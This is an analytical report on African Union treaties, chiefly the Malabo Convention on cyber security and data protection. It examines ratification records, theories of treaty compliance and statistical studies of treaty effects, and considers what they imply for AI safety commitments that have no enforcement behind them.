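# African Union treaties without strong enforcement, and what their record implies for AI safety commitments

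## The African Union, its treaties and the meaning of compliance

The African Union (AU) is an organisation of 55 African states, based in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. It replaced the Organization of African Unity in the early 2000s and has written treaties much faster than its predecessor. In *African International Legal Governance Laboratories*, the legal scholar Wiebusch counts 20 treaties from the four decades before 2000 and more than 40 from the two decades after. They cover subjects from free trade to road safety. In June 2014, heads of state meeting in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, adopted the African Union Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, better known as the Malabo Convention. The AU followed it with a data policy framework in 2022 and a continental strategy on artificial intelligence in 2024.

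The AU can do little to make a government carry these texts out. Whether regional technology rules change what states do when nobody can compel them matters outside Africa too, because many AI safety commitments also have no enforcement behind them. These commitments are promises by a state or company to reduce severe risks from AI, for example by testing models or reporting incidents. African governments have been making technology promises without enforcement behind them since at least 2010, so there is a record to examine.

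### How the African Union can press a state

The Assembly of heads of state and government makes the AU's most authoritative decisions. The Executive Council, made up of ministers, ranks below it. The AU Commission in Addis Ababa is the secretariat, and its chairperson receives the documents by which states join treaties. Eight regional economic communities, including ECOWAS in West Africa, SADC in southern Africa and the East African Community, do much of the work of aligning national laws. Mercy King’ori explains in *RECs* that national authorities still have to write regional policy into their own rules and enforce it.

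Wiebusch sorts the AU's sanctions into six kinds by what a state stands to lose: social, diplomatic, political, economic, legal and security. The AU turns to social sanctions first. The Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts and coups, puts a country on its agenda, or the chairperson of the AU Commission issues a statement of concern. This damages the country's reputation, which is usually the only penalty. Suspension from the AU's activities is much more severe and mostly follows a coup. A government that falls behind on its membership fees can also lose its right to speak and vote.

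Article 23(2) of the Constitutive Act, the AU's founding treaty, allows the Assembly to punish a state that fails to comply with AU decisions and policies, for instance by cutting its transport and communications links with other members. Orji (2018), in *The African Union Convention on Cybersecurity*, argues that the Malabo Convention counts as such a decision, which would make the sanction available once the convention was in force. That seems doubtful for states that never joined, since ratification is meant to let each state choose its own obligations. Orji also found no sign that the AU had ever used Article 23(2). It had punished coups and unpaid fees on other legal grounds, and had rarely punished a failure to implement a treaty.

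Enforcement means penalizing a state for breaking a commitment, through suspension, loss of market access, or a binding judgment that the state actually carries out. Judgments alone have limited effect. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights has authority only over states that have ratified the protocol establishing it. King'ori points out that those states can withdraw and that ignoring a ruling has few material consequences. The older African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which is separate from the AU Commission, hears complaints against governments. According to Media Rights Agenda's *ACHPR Conducts Audit of Unimplemented Decisions, Issues Recommendations to Facilitate Monitoring*, the African Commission recently audited its decisions from 1994 to the end of 2024 because it lacked data on whether states had implemented them.

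The remaining option is persuasion. In October 2025, according to allAfrica's *Gambia*, the human-rights commission's vice-chairperson, Janet Ramatoulie Sallah-Njie, urged governments to ratify the Malabo Convention. She was speaking in Banjul, the capital of The Gambia, which had not ratified the convention.

### From signature to conduct

The Assembly's adoption of a treaty does not bind any state. Each government has to join separately, and then do much more before anything changes in practice. The Malabo Convention shows the many stages at which a government can stop.

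A state first signs a treaty, which expresses support but usually creates no duty to carry it out. The African Union's official status list (2024) shows that Benin signed in January 2015 but had no ratification recorded by July 2024. Algeria's row on the same list is blank, even though Algeria was interested enough in the subject to chair the committee that drafted the United Nations' cybercrime convention, according to Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025).

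A state ratifies a treaty to agree to be bound by it. A state that never signed can do the same by acceding, as Angola did in February 2020. The state must then deposit its ratification or accession document with the chairperson of the AU Commission, which can take a long time. Cape Verde ratified in November 2020 but did not deposit its document until February 2022, and for those fifteen months its ratification did not count towards the number the convention needed to enter into force.

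Entry into force is the date from which a treaty binds its parties. For the Malabo Convention it came thirty days after the fifteenth deposit. Mauritania supplied that one on 9 May 2023, so the convention took effect on 8 June, as Diallo (2024), in *Entry into Force of the Malabo Convention*, sets out, nearly nine years after its adoption. Even then it bound only the states that had joined, which by October 2025 came to 16 of the 55. (The AU's own bookkeeping has lagged behind. Its treaty table, the African Union's *OAU/AU Treaties, Conventions, Protocols & Charters*, includes updates from June 2026 but gives no entry-into-force date for the Malabo Convention.)

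Domestication means writing the treaty's duties into national law, and how much work this takes depends partly on the constitution. Orji contrasts Nigeria with Benin. In Nigeria, a treaty has no force in domestic law until the National Assembly enacts it. In Benin, a ratified treaty outranks ordinary laws as soon as the government publishes it, provided the other parties apply it too. Benin would still need to legislate, because most of the Malabo Convention consists of instructions to pass laws and set up institutions, and a court could not create a regulator from a published treaty. Neither country had ratified the convention by July 2024, so the difference had not yet had any practical effect.

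At the implementation stage, a state gives a law budgets, staff and institutions, and makes decisions under it. This depends on the state's oversight capacity, meaning the money, staff, skills and legal powers it has to check what companies and its own agencies do. According to Orji, about 40 African states had cybersecurity laws in June 2018, but only about 20 had a national cybersecurity policy and 18 had a national emergency response team for computer incidents. He blames poor funding, a shortage of experts, and governments that were concerned with terrorism and HIV and did not see cybersecurity as a priority.

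The last step is changed conduct, such as a company no longer collecting data it has no right to, or a ministry seeking the regulator's permission before linking two databases. This step is the hardest to observe, so most published counts measure an earlier one.

### Compliance and treaty effect

Compliance is conduct that matches a commitment, whatever the cause. A treaty's effect is the difference between what a state does and what it would have done without the treaty. The two are easy to confuse because only compliance is visible. Nobody can observe what Kenya or Senegal would have done if the Malabo Convention had not existed.

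By King'ori's account, Kenya was already working on a data-protection bill when the East African Community set up a task force on digital law in December 2007, more than two years before that community adopted its framework and well before the AU adopted the Malabo Convention. Kenya later created a data-protection authority, the national regulator that applies a data-protection law. That regulator only began consulting on whether Kenya should join the Malabo Convention in September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner closes consultation on accession* (2025). If Kenya joins, it will already have a data law and a regulator, so it would comply with those two duties, but the treaty effect would be roughly zero.

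The continental totals have the same problem. Diallo reports that 33 African countries had laws on electronic transactions and personal data around the time the convention took effect. Only 15 states were parties then, so at least 18 of the 33 had legislated without any duty under the convention to do so. Officials may well have borrowed from a draft that had been circulating since 2011, but a count of laws can't show whether they did.

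A treaty can also change what a state does without bringing it into compliance. A state with no privacy law might join the convention, pass a privacy law, and then leave its new regulator without money. It would be in breach, because the convention requires adequate resources, yet the treaty may have changed its conduct more than it ever changed Kenya's.

### What the Malabo Convention requires

The convention covers three subjects in one treaty: electronic commerce, personal data, and cybersecurity and cybercrime (African Union, 2014). Chatham House thinks combining them was a mistake that slowed ratification, because African countries have generally legislated on data protection and cybersecurity separately.

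The e-commerce chapter is mostly consumer law. It requires online sellers to identify themselves and state their prices clearly, requires state parties to ban direct marketing without prior consent, and gives electronic signatures and documents legal standing.

The data-protection chapter is the most demanding. Each party must establish a legal framework that protects personal data and punishes violations of privacy, and must create an independent authority to apply it. Members of the authority may not sit in the government, run a business, own shares in the technology sector or take instructions from anyone. The state must give the authority the staff, equipment and money it needs. The authority can audit data processing, issue warnings, withdraw authorisations and impose fines, and in an emergency it can block processing. Anyone who wants to process biometric or genetic data needs its permission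 first. Under one clause, which now amounts to an AI rule, a person should not be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects if it rests solely on automated processing that evaluates personal traits.

Under the cyber security chapter, parties must have a national policy and strategy, and must criminalise offences such as unauthorised access and the interception of data. They also undertake to require vendors of digital products to submit to vulnerability and safety assessments by independent experts and to disclose the findings. This is probably the convention's closest equivalent to the outside testing that people now propose for AI models.

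Some of these duties are much firmer than others. An outsider can more or less check whether a state has an independent data-protection authority. But on cybercrime each party adopts the measures "it deems effective", and on critical infrastructure those it deems necessary, so it is difficult to say what a breach would look like.

Article 32 makes the AU responsible for monitoring compliance with the convention. The chairperson of the Commission must keep the Assembly informed about "the establishment and monitoring of the operational mechanism" meant to oversee it. The mechanism's tasks include gathering information on cybercrime, advising governments, and sending the Executive Council regular reports on "the progress made by each State Party in the implementation" of the convention. No article requires the parties to submit their own reports, so without the mechanism there is no routine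 source of information on what they have done.

The convention's monitoring mechanism does not seem to exist. Orji wrote in 2018 that the AU had not yet formally established it, which was understandable because the convention was not yet in force. There appears to be no public record of the AU creating it since. King'ori, writing in February 2024, found no independent African body responsible for ensuring that states apply the data-protection rules consistently. Chatham House's 2025 proposal for a continental mechanism to track the UN cybercrime convention does not mention an existing one to build on, though this is weaker evidence because the proposal concerns a different treaty.

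There are few other ways to hold parties accountable. Parties settle disputes by negotiation, then by mediation or other peaceful means, and the text only encourages them to use the AU's procedures. A party can leave on one year's notice. Orji suggests a route through human-rights law, in which a victim could take a state before the African human-rights bodies if its failure to legislate let cybercriminals violate people's rights. He cites European cases that Finland lost for much the same reason. The legal reasoning is sound enough, but the victim would still depend on a court whose rulings states can ignore with few consequences.

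The Malabo Convention will also be hard to amend. In June 2022, a year before it took effect, the AU was already seeking a consultant to recommend changes, in a notice titled *Consultancy Services to Review the Malabo Convention* (2022). Under Article 37, amendments enter into force by the same rule as the original, which on its face means another fifteen ratifications.

### Binding and non-binding texts

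African governments have also agreed to many documents that create no legal obligation, and these are often presented together with treaties. *Data and AI in Africa* (2025), a set of teaching slides from the African School on Internet Governance (AfriSIG), lists the AU's data framework and AI strategy alongside the Malabo Convention, and a reader could easily assume that all three are equally binding.

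| Text | Adopted | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance (Democracy Charter) | AU, 2007 | Treaty, in force since 2012; binds states that ratified |
| ECOWAS Supplementary Act on Personal Data Protection | ECOWAS, 2010 | Binds ECOWAS members |
| Malabo Convention | AU, 2014 | Treaty, in force since 2023; binds states that ratified |
| East African Community framework for cyber laws | EAC, 2010 | Recommendations |
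| SADC model law on data protection | SADC, 2012 | Voluntary template for national laws |
| AU Data Policy Framework | AU, 2022 | Policy guidance |
| Continental AI Strategy | AU, 2024 | Strategy, with no treaty obligations |

Wiebusch argues that a treaty signals a more credible commitment than a declaration or model law. It also opens up mechanisms, such as state reports and cases before the African Court, that are generally unavailable for these softer texts. Under the Democracy Charter, for example, parties must report to the AU Commission on what they have done, though only Togo and Rwanda had prepared reports by the time he wrote. He thinks declarations and model laws still carry some weight because they guide governments towards a common position.

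In data protection, though, a text's legal status has been a poor guide to its effect. The ECOWAS act is the strongest regional text on paper, because a member state that violates it can be brought before the ECOWAS Court of Justice, but King’ori finds that ECOWAS has struggled to enforce it. SADC's model law is not binding, yet South Africa consulted it when writing its own data-protection rules.

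## Why states might keep unenforced promises, and what statistical studies find

ECOWAS struggled to enforce a binding act, while South Africa drew on a model law that it was free to ignore. Lawyers and political scientists have argued for decades about why governments act on some international rules and neglect others. They disagree mainly about why states break promises, and so about whether the remedy is money, a clearer text or a penalty.

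### Vague rules and weak ministries

The best-known optimists are the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. In *On Compliance* (1993), they openly assume that states tend to keep their treaties. They argue that nobody can measure the overall level of compliance, because nobody can say how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. The opposite claim, that states keep promises only when it benefits them, is just as hard to test. They prefer their assumption because it is more useful to people trying to improve compliance.

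States could plausibly keep promises that nobody enforces. Governments have few people to analyse policy and cannot recalculate costs and benefits every week, so officials tend to follow whatever rule exists. States choose which treaties to join, and years of negotiation lead their ministries to work out what they want. Officials also accept that law binds them, so anyone who proposes an outright violation has to justify it at length.

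Chayes and Chayes therefore look for causes of non-compliance other than bad faith, such as ambiguity in a treaty's wording. The main postwar trade agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), banned import quotas. Under pressure from American steelmakers, the Nixon administration's lawyers arranged for Japanese producers to limit their own exports "voluntarily". Whether that broke the agreement is a matter of interpretation.

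Another cause is lack of capacity. Even the poorest government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. A promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent is much harder to keep, because the government has to change what power stations and drivers do. That takes legislation, detailed regulations, scientific judgement and money. The Malabo Convention consists mostly of promises of this harder kind.

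Regulatory treaties aim for social and economic changes that take years, so a state checked early may appear to be in breach when it is only late.

If this account is right, breaches should be most common where the text is vague and the ministry is poor, and clearer rules, paid staff or longer deadlines should reduce them. The account poorly explains compliance with the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution. The text was clear and undisputed, the parties had enough time, and a statistical test found no sign that states with more political capacity complied better. But most of the protocol's parties are European, and their capacity probably varies much less than that of AU members.

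Friel (2014), in *Defender, Not Promotor*, a study of the AU's democracy treaties, points to a weakness specific to Africa. Think-tanks and AU officials drafted many of the organisation's rules, partly so that no single state would dominate, and governments therefore felt little ownership of them. Chayes and Chayes expect negotiation to teach a government its own interests, but they acknowledge that developing countries with small bureaucracies may leave much to their delegates' judgement. A finance ministry that never debated a draft may learn the treaty's cost only after ratification.

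### The enforcement reply

In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that high compliance may only show that states promise very little. They judged a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Suppose a treaty asks ten countries to cut a pollutant by 5 percent when cheaper technology is already cutting it by 8 percent. All ten would comply, but the treaty would have no effect on pollution. A shallow treaty needs no enforcement because nobody gains much by cheating. As a treaty gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows, and the penalty has to grow with it.

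In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs opposes what he and others call the managerial school. This school holds that formal penalties are almost irrelevant, because the few breaches that occur come from unclear treaty texts and states that lack the capacity to comply. Downs's side accepts that breaches are few but disagrees with the managerial school about why.

Chayes and Chayes concede part of this. They note in a footnote that members of the whaling convention fully complied with their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. They also accept that a government may join a human-rights treaty to please some audience, with little intention of complying.

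States can enforce a treaty even if its text contains no penalties. The American–Soviet arms agreements had none, but each side could expect retaliation if it cheated dramatically. Friel explains that this rarely works for democracy treaties because a rigged election in one country does little harm to its neighbours, so they have little reason to respond. Data protection is similar, since Cameroon loses almost nothing if Chad fails to protect Chadians' health records.

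On the enforcement view, compliance should fall as a treaty demands more, unless the penalties also rise. The Malabo Convention is a reasonable place to look for this effect because it requires governments to create an independent regulator that can fine their own ministries, with no credible penalty if they don't.

### Pressure at home, from other governments and from markets

Other scholars think that capacity and punishment don't sufficiently explain why states keep their promises. The political scientist Beth Simmons argues in her 2009 book *Mobilizing for Human Rights* that the pressure to comply comes from inside the country. Ratification puts a subject on the legislature's agenda, gives litigants a legal argument and gives campaigners something to organise around. She expects the largest effects in countries that are neither stable democracies nor harsh autocracies, because people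 in stable democracies mostly have their rights already and people in harsh autocracies cannot safely demand them.

That prediction looks promising for Africa, where many states fall in between. Friel is sceptical, because voters can punish a government for breaking a treaty only if they hear about it, which takes a free press, independent courts and some familiarity with the text. She notes that organisations outside government had little part in writing or publicising the AU's treaties.

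The legal scholars Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks stress socialisation, especially acculturation, in which a government copies its peers because it feels pressure to fit in, whether or not anyone has convinced it that the policy is good. If this happens, we would expect states to pass similar laws and create similar offices at around the same time, regardless of local need, and practice to fall well short of the laws. Goodman and Jinks think this gap can narrow later, because formal adoption gives local advocates a foothold.

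Friel takes a less hopeful explanation from the legal scholar Oona Hathaway. Joining a treaty is also a public statement, which can improve a government's reputation with donors and investors. If nobody checks whether the government complies, it keeps that benefit without having to change. Friel quotes a 2009 report by the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa, which found members' commitment to AU documents "more formal than substantive". On Hathaway's account, joining could even do harm, since it may relieve the pressure on a government to change.

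Finally, customers may pressure states to comply. A bank, airline or foreign buyer may refuse to deal with a country whose rules it does not trust, as can happen under Europe's data-protection rules. If so, the countries that sell the most of the affected service should comply first, whether or not they have ratified a treaty.

### Putting the accounts together

These explanations fit together in a simple rule. A state complies if it is able to, and if

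*cost ≤ (chance of a sanction × size of the sanction) + reputational gain + domestic gain + market gain*

The cost includes money and lost political control, minus any benefit the government would get from the policy even without the treaty. If this net cost is zero or negative, a state that is able to act will do so without a treaty, so the treaty has no effect. Reputational gain means better standing with other governments and donors. Domestic gain means votes, avoided lawsuits and less pressure from campaigners. Vague text lowers the cost by letting a government choose an undemanding interpretation, and lowers the chance of a sanction by making a breach hard to prove.

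The managerial school writes mostly about ability, and Downs and his co-authors mostly about the bracket. Simmons writes about domestic gain. Goodman and Jinks's work fits mostly under reputation, though socialisation can also change what a government counts as a cost.

Two imaginary states have both promised to set up a regulator that needs 20 inspectors. All the numbers in this example are invented, and costs and benefits are in arbitrary units.

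| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors it has | 4 | 30 |
| Cost of complying | 6 | 15 |
| Reputational + domestic + market gain | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 |
| With no outside action | Willing but unable | Able but unwilling |
| With a 50% chance of a sanction worth 20 | Gains rise to 17, but it still has 4 inspectors. Fails | Gains rise to 17, above the cost of 15. Complies |
| With foreign funding for 16 inspectors | Has 20 inspectors, and 7 exceeds 6. Complies | Cost falls to 13, but gains are still 7. Fails |

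State B has a lot to lose by complying because the regulator would stop the ruling party from using government databases against its opponents. Funding some inspectors would save it a little money but wouldn't change that. State B needs another 8 units of incentive to comply and the sanction is worth 20, so the threat works only if its government believes there is at least a 40 percent chance of being sanctioned. This is difficult for the AU, which, as Orji found, has rarely punished a failure to implement a treaty. If the chance is close to zero, even a much larger sanction would make little difference.

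The example simplifies two things. A sanction might eventually push State A to hire inspectors, if it has the money. And a real government that does not want a regulator will often claim it can't afford one, so State B can look like State A from outside. One way to tell them apart is to offer the help and see whether the government takes it.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

The largest statistical test of whether treaties work appeared in August 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law at York University in Canada, led the project. It took ten years, he recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. His team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. They then combined the results of the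 82 higher-quality studies into overall estimates, a method called meta-analysis.

The evaluations measured very different things, from trade flows to child labour. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, explains that the team converted every result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty). The team then compared results across six policy areas: trade and finance, the environment, security, human rights, humanitarian crises and maritime issues.

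Only trade and finance treaties reliably had their intended effects. In the other five areas the team found no measurable effect overall, and some treaties seemed to do harm. Even among studies of social and civil liberties, the GATT was associated with two of the largest benefits, less child labour and easier migration to new member countries. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with the most harmful effects, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human-rights treaties for the diplomatic reward because they expect few consequences for breaking them, which is close to Hathaway's argument.

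The team also looked at four features that negotiators can write into a treaty: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency, and enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's bodies. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work?*, that trade treaties worked with or without enforcement, possibly because a country that cheats on trade can lose business anyway.

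This finding is discouraging for the Malabo Convention. The AU could still set up the missing monitoring mechanism, but oversight and reporting are among the features that made no measurable difference. The finding is less informative about public criticism, the AU's usual penalty. The published plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming" as a form of enforcement alongside fines and legal penalties, but the examples in the final summary are all harsher than public criticism.

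Treaties from smaller negotiating forums tended to do better, perhaps because a text gets weaker as negotiators accommodate more governments. Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, a news report on the study, lists regional arrangements among the best performers, including the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the Treaty of Asunción, which founded the South American trade bloc Mercosur. Both deal heavily in trade, so their success may have more to do with subject than with size, and it is weak evidence that AU treaties would do as well.

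Studies that measured change from signature found the largest effects. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, those that measured it from ratification found much smaller effects, and those that started from entry into force found none. The team concludes that treaties work mainly by socialising governments during negotiation and signature. If so, the Malabo Convention probably had most of its influence in the years around 2014, and its long-delayed entry into force in 2023 changed little.

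Socialisation is an inference from the dates, and other explanations fit them too. *Before ratification*, a study of trade agreements between rich and developing countries, suggests that a government that wants an agreement to take effect may change its policies early to win over groups in the partner country that could block ratification there. Developing countries adopted car-emission standards between signing and ratifying such agreements. This kind of bargaining seems unlikely to have helped the Malabo Convention, which any fifteen states could bring into force by joining and which offered no market access in return. Governments may also sign treaties when they are already changing their policies.

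Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) uses this conclusion to support a proposal to link safety certification to trade.

### How far to trust the pooled result

The Z-statistic is a weak measure of how much good a treaty does. If a treaty reduces child labour by 2 percentage points and a study estimates this with a standard error of 1, Z is 2. A study with four times as much data would typically have a standard error of about 0.5 and a Z of 4, although the treaty's effect is the same. An average of Z-statistics therefore reflects how clearly researchers could detect effects much more than how big the effects were.

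Differences in measurement probably tilt the comparison towards trade treaties. Customs offices record imports every month, while governments hide torture, censorship and misuse of personal data. Poor measurement makes real effects harder to detect, so a human-rights treaty could do some good and still appear ineffective compared with a trade treaty.

It is also unclear what an average across such different outcomes means. The political scientists Tara Slough and Scott Tyson, writing about meta-analysis in general, argue that combining studies makes sense only if they compare the same kind of treatment and measure the same kind of outcome. Studies of a whaling treaty and a treaty on prisoners differ in both. Splitting the results by policy area helps, but each area still contains a wide mix of treaties and outcomes.

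The finding about enforcement has a separate problem, because nobody assigned penalties to treaties at random. Governments may accept penalties most readily where they already expect to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. Or negotiators may insist on penalties where cheating is most tempting, which would make enforcement look less effective than it is. The review's evidence cannot show which happened. The team did plan its comparison of enforcement mechanisms in advance, so the result is less likely to have come from searching the data until something turned up.

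Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties have "either not worked or have been insufficiently studied", which is a much milder claim than the headline. The review gives negotiators reason to doubt that reporting and oversight clauses will do much by themselves. But it does not show that every unenforced treaty is useless, and it contains too little about African regional treaties to settle the question for them.

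### How the choice to join distorts the numbers

States choose whether to ratify, which makes every study of ratification difficult because the states that join a treaty may be those that would have acted anyway. This is called a selection effect.

The bias that arises when states join treaties they already plan to follow can be large. Suppose six of ten countries are already planning a data-protection law. Five of those six join a convention, and so does one of the four with no plans. Five years later, the six planners have their laws and the other four do not. Five of the six countries that joined have a law (83 percent), compared with one of the four that stayed out (25 percent). The convention appears to have more than tripled the rate, even though it had no effect on which countries passed a law.

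The most common way to reduce this problem is to compare each country with itself before and after ratification, using what statisticians call country fixed effects. These remove the influence of anything about a country that stays constant, such as its colonial history. Chilton and Posner (2018) give a famous example from economics. Because richer countries are more often democracies, earlier researchers had concluded that rising income makes countries democratic. The correlation did not hold up once later researchers added fixed effects or otherwise accounted for trends in both income and democracy. An apparent treaty effect can disappear in the same way.

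Fixed effects do not remove a trend specific to one country. If Ghana's civil service has been improving for a decade, a treaty that Ghana joins midway through will appear to have caused some of the improvement. Another method, instrumental variables, requires a factor that affects whether a state joins but has no other influence on its conduct, and such factors are hard to find.

The bias can also make a treaty look harmful. A government criticized for its human-rights record may ratify a treaty to win goodwill, and its conduct may then keep getting worse. That could explain some of the poor results for the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Almost every country joined it, most within a few years, so there are hardly any countries left to compare them with.

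### Do African democracy treaties go with more democracy?

Friel's paper, published by the United Nations University's institute for regional integration studies, is a rare statistical test of the AU's own commitments. She noticed that African countries became much more democratic in the 1990s, before the AU made democracy one of its aims, and that progress slowed afterwards. She then asked whether states that ratified the AU's instruments did better than those that did not.

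She studied seven instruments adopted between 2001 and 2007 that mention democratic governance. They include the Democracy Charter, the AU's anti-corruption convention, its youth charter, and the African Peer Review Mechanism, a voluntary scheme in which heads of state review one another's governance. The data cover 1999 to 2011. She measured democracy in each country and year with Polity IV scores, which run from −10 (complete autocracy) to +10 (full democracy), and repeated the tests with ratings from the American organisation Freedom House. She included only countries that had been at least partly democratic the year before, because she wanted to know whether democracies lasted and improved. That left fewer than 400 observations.

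She mainly used a regression to estimate how the democracy score varies with ratification, holding constant the previous year's score, income per person, economic growth, internal conflict, British colonial rule and the general trend over time. She measured ratification in several ways, including the number of instruments a state had ratified and the years since it ratified each one.

The total number of instruments had a weak, statistically insignificant negative relationship with democracy. Most individual instruments had no significant relationship with it either. The anti-corruption convention and the youth charter were associated with slight improvements. The Democracy Charter, which deals only with democracy, had a strong and significant negative relationship with Polity scores.

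Friel also compares Ethiopia and Zambia. Both scored 1 on Polity in 1999, and over the next twelve years they ratified nearly the same instruments, mostly in the same years. Ethiopia's score did not change, while Zambia's rose to 7, which she attributes to competitive parties and an active civil society. If the instruments had a strong effect, the two scores should have changed by more similar amounts. Zambia also improved more even though it joined both the peer-review scheme and the Democracy Charter three years after Ethiopia.

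The Democracy Charter is unlikely to have made countries less democratic. It entered into force in 2012, after the data end, and only 17 states had ratified it by 2011. A coup can lower a country's Polity score by several points in a single year, so two or three bad years among so few ratifiers could produce a negative result. The regression is better evidence that joining brought no quick improvement than that it did damage.

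Friel considers selection effects and finds that countries with high democracy scores were no more likely to ratify than countries with low ones. This leaves open whether governments whose democracies were deteriorating were especially likely to ratify. She considered instrumental variables beyond the scope of her paper. Mostly insignificant results also don't prove that the effect is zero. By 2011, 47 of the AU's 54 members at the time had ratified two of the seven instruments, which leaves little variation to study.

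The two instruments with slightly positive results both have bodies that follow up on them, and she reads this as support for stronger review. Hoffman's team, however, found no benefit from oversight. Her coefficients are small, and she concedes that they may be spurious because neither text is mainly about democracy, so they are weak evidence against Hoffman's larger study.

Military coups are the exception in Friel's account. By the time she wrote, the AU had suspended every member that had suffered one, almost automatically, and most of them later returned to civilian rule. She counts 8 successful coups in the 2000s, against 16 in the 1990s and 22 in the 1980s, and credits the AU with deterring some of them. Suspension after a coup is the closest the AU comes to a certain sanction. But the decline in coups had begun before the AU existed, and between 2020 and 2023 soldiers seized power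 in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon even though they could expect suspension. Suspension may matter little to officers who stand to gain control of a country.

There seems to be no comparable regression for the Malabo Convention, and one would be weak today because the convention has so few parties and took effect so recently. A better start would be to record when each state signed and ratified it, and whether the state already had its own law by then.

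## Ratification records of African Union treaties

The African Union (AU) publishes the dates on which states signed and joined the Malabo Convention, but it updates them slowly. The newest official list seems to be the one dated 8 July 2024, ten years after the AU adopted the convention. The 55 member states fall into four groups.

| Action by July 2024 | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| Signed and ratified | 8 | Congo, Ghana, Mauritania, Mozambique, Rwanda, São Tomé and Príncipe, Togo, Zambia |
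| Acceded without signing | 8 | Angola, Cape Verde, Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea, Mauritius, Namibia, Niger, Senegal |
| Signed only | 13 | Benin, Cameroon, Chad, Comoros, Djibouti, The Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, Lesotho, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, South Africa, Sudan, Tunisia |
| Nothing | 26 | All others, including Algeria, Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya and Morocco |

Signing was a poor predictor of joining. Of the 21 states that signed, 8 (38 percent) ratified, and of the 34 that never signed, 8 (24 percent) acceded. Signing is easy for a president or minister at an AU summit, and seven of the first eight signatures came within days of one, including three on 29 January 2016. Hoffman's team found that treaties in general have their largest effects around signature, but most governments that signed this treaty did little about it afterwards.

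The convention also covers fewer people than would be expected from 16 states, because none of Africa's seven most populous countries (Nigeria, Ethiopia, Egypt, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, South Africa and Kenya) had joined.

Senegal deposited the first ratification in August 2016, more than two years after adoption. There were no deposits in 2017, two in 2018, three each in 2019 and 2020, and two a year from 2021 to 2023. São Tomé and Príncipe made the sixteenth in February 2024 and is the only state on the list that joined after the convention entered into force. Five others, including South Africa and Nigeria, signed between February 2023 and January 2024, but none had ratified by July.

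The delay between signature and deposit almost always comes before ratification. Rwanda took seven months, while Mauritania and São Tomé and Príncipe each took more than eight years. Ten of the sixteen parties deposited their documents within a month of ratifying.

### How many parties there are now

Chatham House still counted 16 parties at the end of October 2025. Youth Democracy Cohort's *The Malabo Convention* (2026), a page campaigning for ratification, gives 20 but does not name them, and no public AU list seems to support the figure. For 20 to be right, four more states would have had to join in about a year, more than in any year so far. That is possible, but the campaigners may have mistaken signatures for ratifications, since 21 states have signed.

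They may also have counted states that have approved the convention at home but not deposited the document. Approval without deposit also happens with other treaties. The AU's committee on children's rights, ACERWC (2026), was told that Somalia had ratified the African Children's Charter domestically but was not yet a party because the AU Commission had not received the paperwork. For the Malabo Convention, 16 is the best-supported number, though the true figure could be slightly higher.

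Kenya has decided to join the Malabo Convention but is not yet a party, which is why some accounts describe it as acceding while others urge it to ratify. The Cabinet has approved accession, according to *Kenya Undertakes Stakeholder Consultations on Accession to the Malabo Convention* (2025), an announcement by Kenya's data regulator, the ODPC. In September 2026, a year after the regulator's consultation, Naliaka reported in *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya* that the National Assembly still had to approve it.

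### Malabo compared with other treaties

The Malabo Convention has fewer members than a typical AU treaty. *Accelerating the Ratification, Domestication, and Implementation of African Union Treaties*, the revised plan for a United Nations Development Programme project with the AU, reports that when the project began in 2018, an average of 66 percent of member states had signed a given treaty and 42 percent had ratified it. In July 2024, 38 percent had signed the Malabo Convention and 29 percent had ratified it. Part of the gap is due to age, because the averages include treaties from the 1960s that governments have had decades to join.

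The African Union's online table of treaties has columns for adoption, entry into force and last update, but it omits the entry date for many treaties, so comparing how long they took to enter into force requires care. For the Malabo Convention, the update date is 11 May 2020, the day Angola deposited its accession, which could be mistaken for the entry date. Data Protection Africa (2023) and the Council of Europe's *Workshop 7* (2025) both support an entry date of June 2023. The table also gives an update date but no entry date for the treaty creating the African Medicines Agency, which has been in force since 2021.

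The table gives 22 June 2026 for the Road Safety Charter, but Ntutumu's *African Road Safety Charter to Enter Into Force as Mozambique Ratifies* (2026) reported that February that Mozambique had just deposited the ratification that would bring the charter into force 30 days later. For the free-trade agreement, the AU gives 22 May 2019 and most accounts give 30 May, but the number of months is the same either way. The other treaties below have separate entry and update dates.

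| Treaty | Adopted | Entered into force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Continental Free Trade Area agreement | March 2018 | May 2019 | 14 months |
| Corruption Convention | July 2003 | August 2006 | 3 years |
| Decentralisation Charter | June 2014 | January 2019 | 4½ years |
| Democracy Charter | January 2007 | February 2012 | 5 years |
| Statistics Charter | February 2009 | February 2015 | 6 years |
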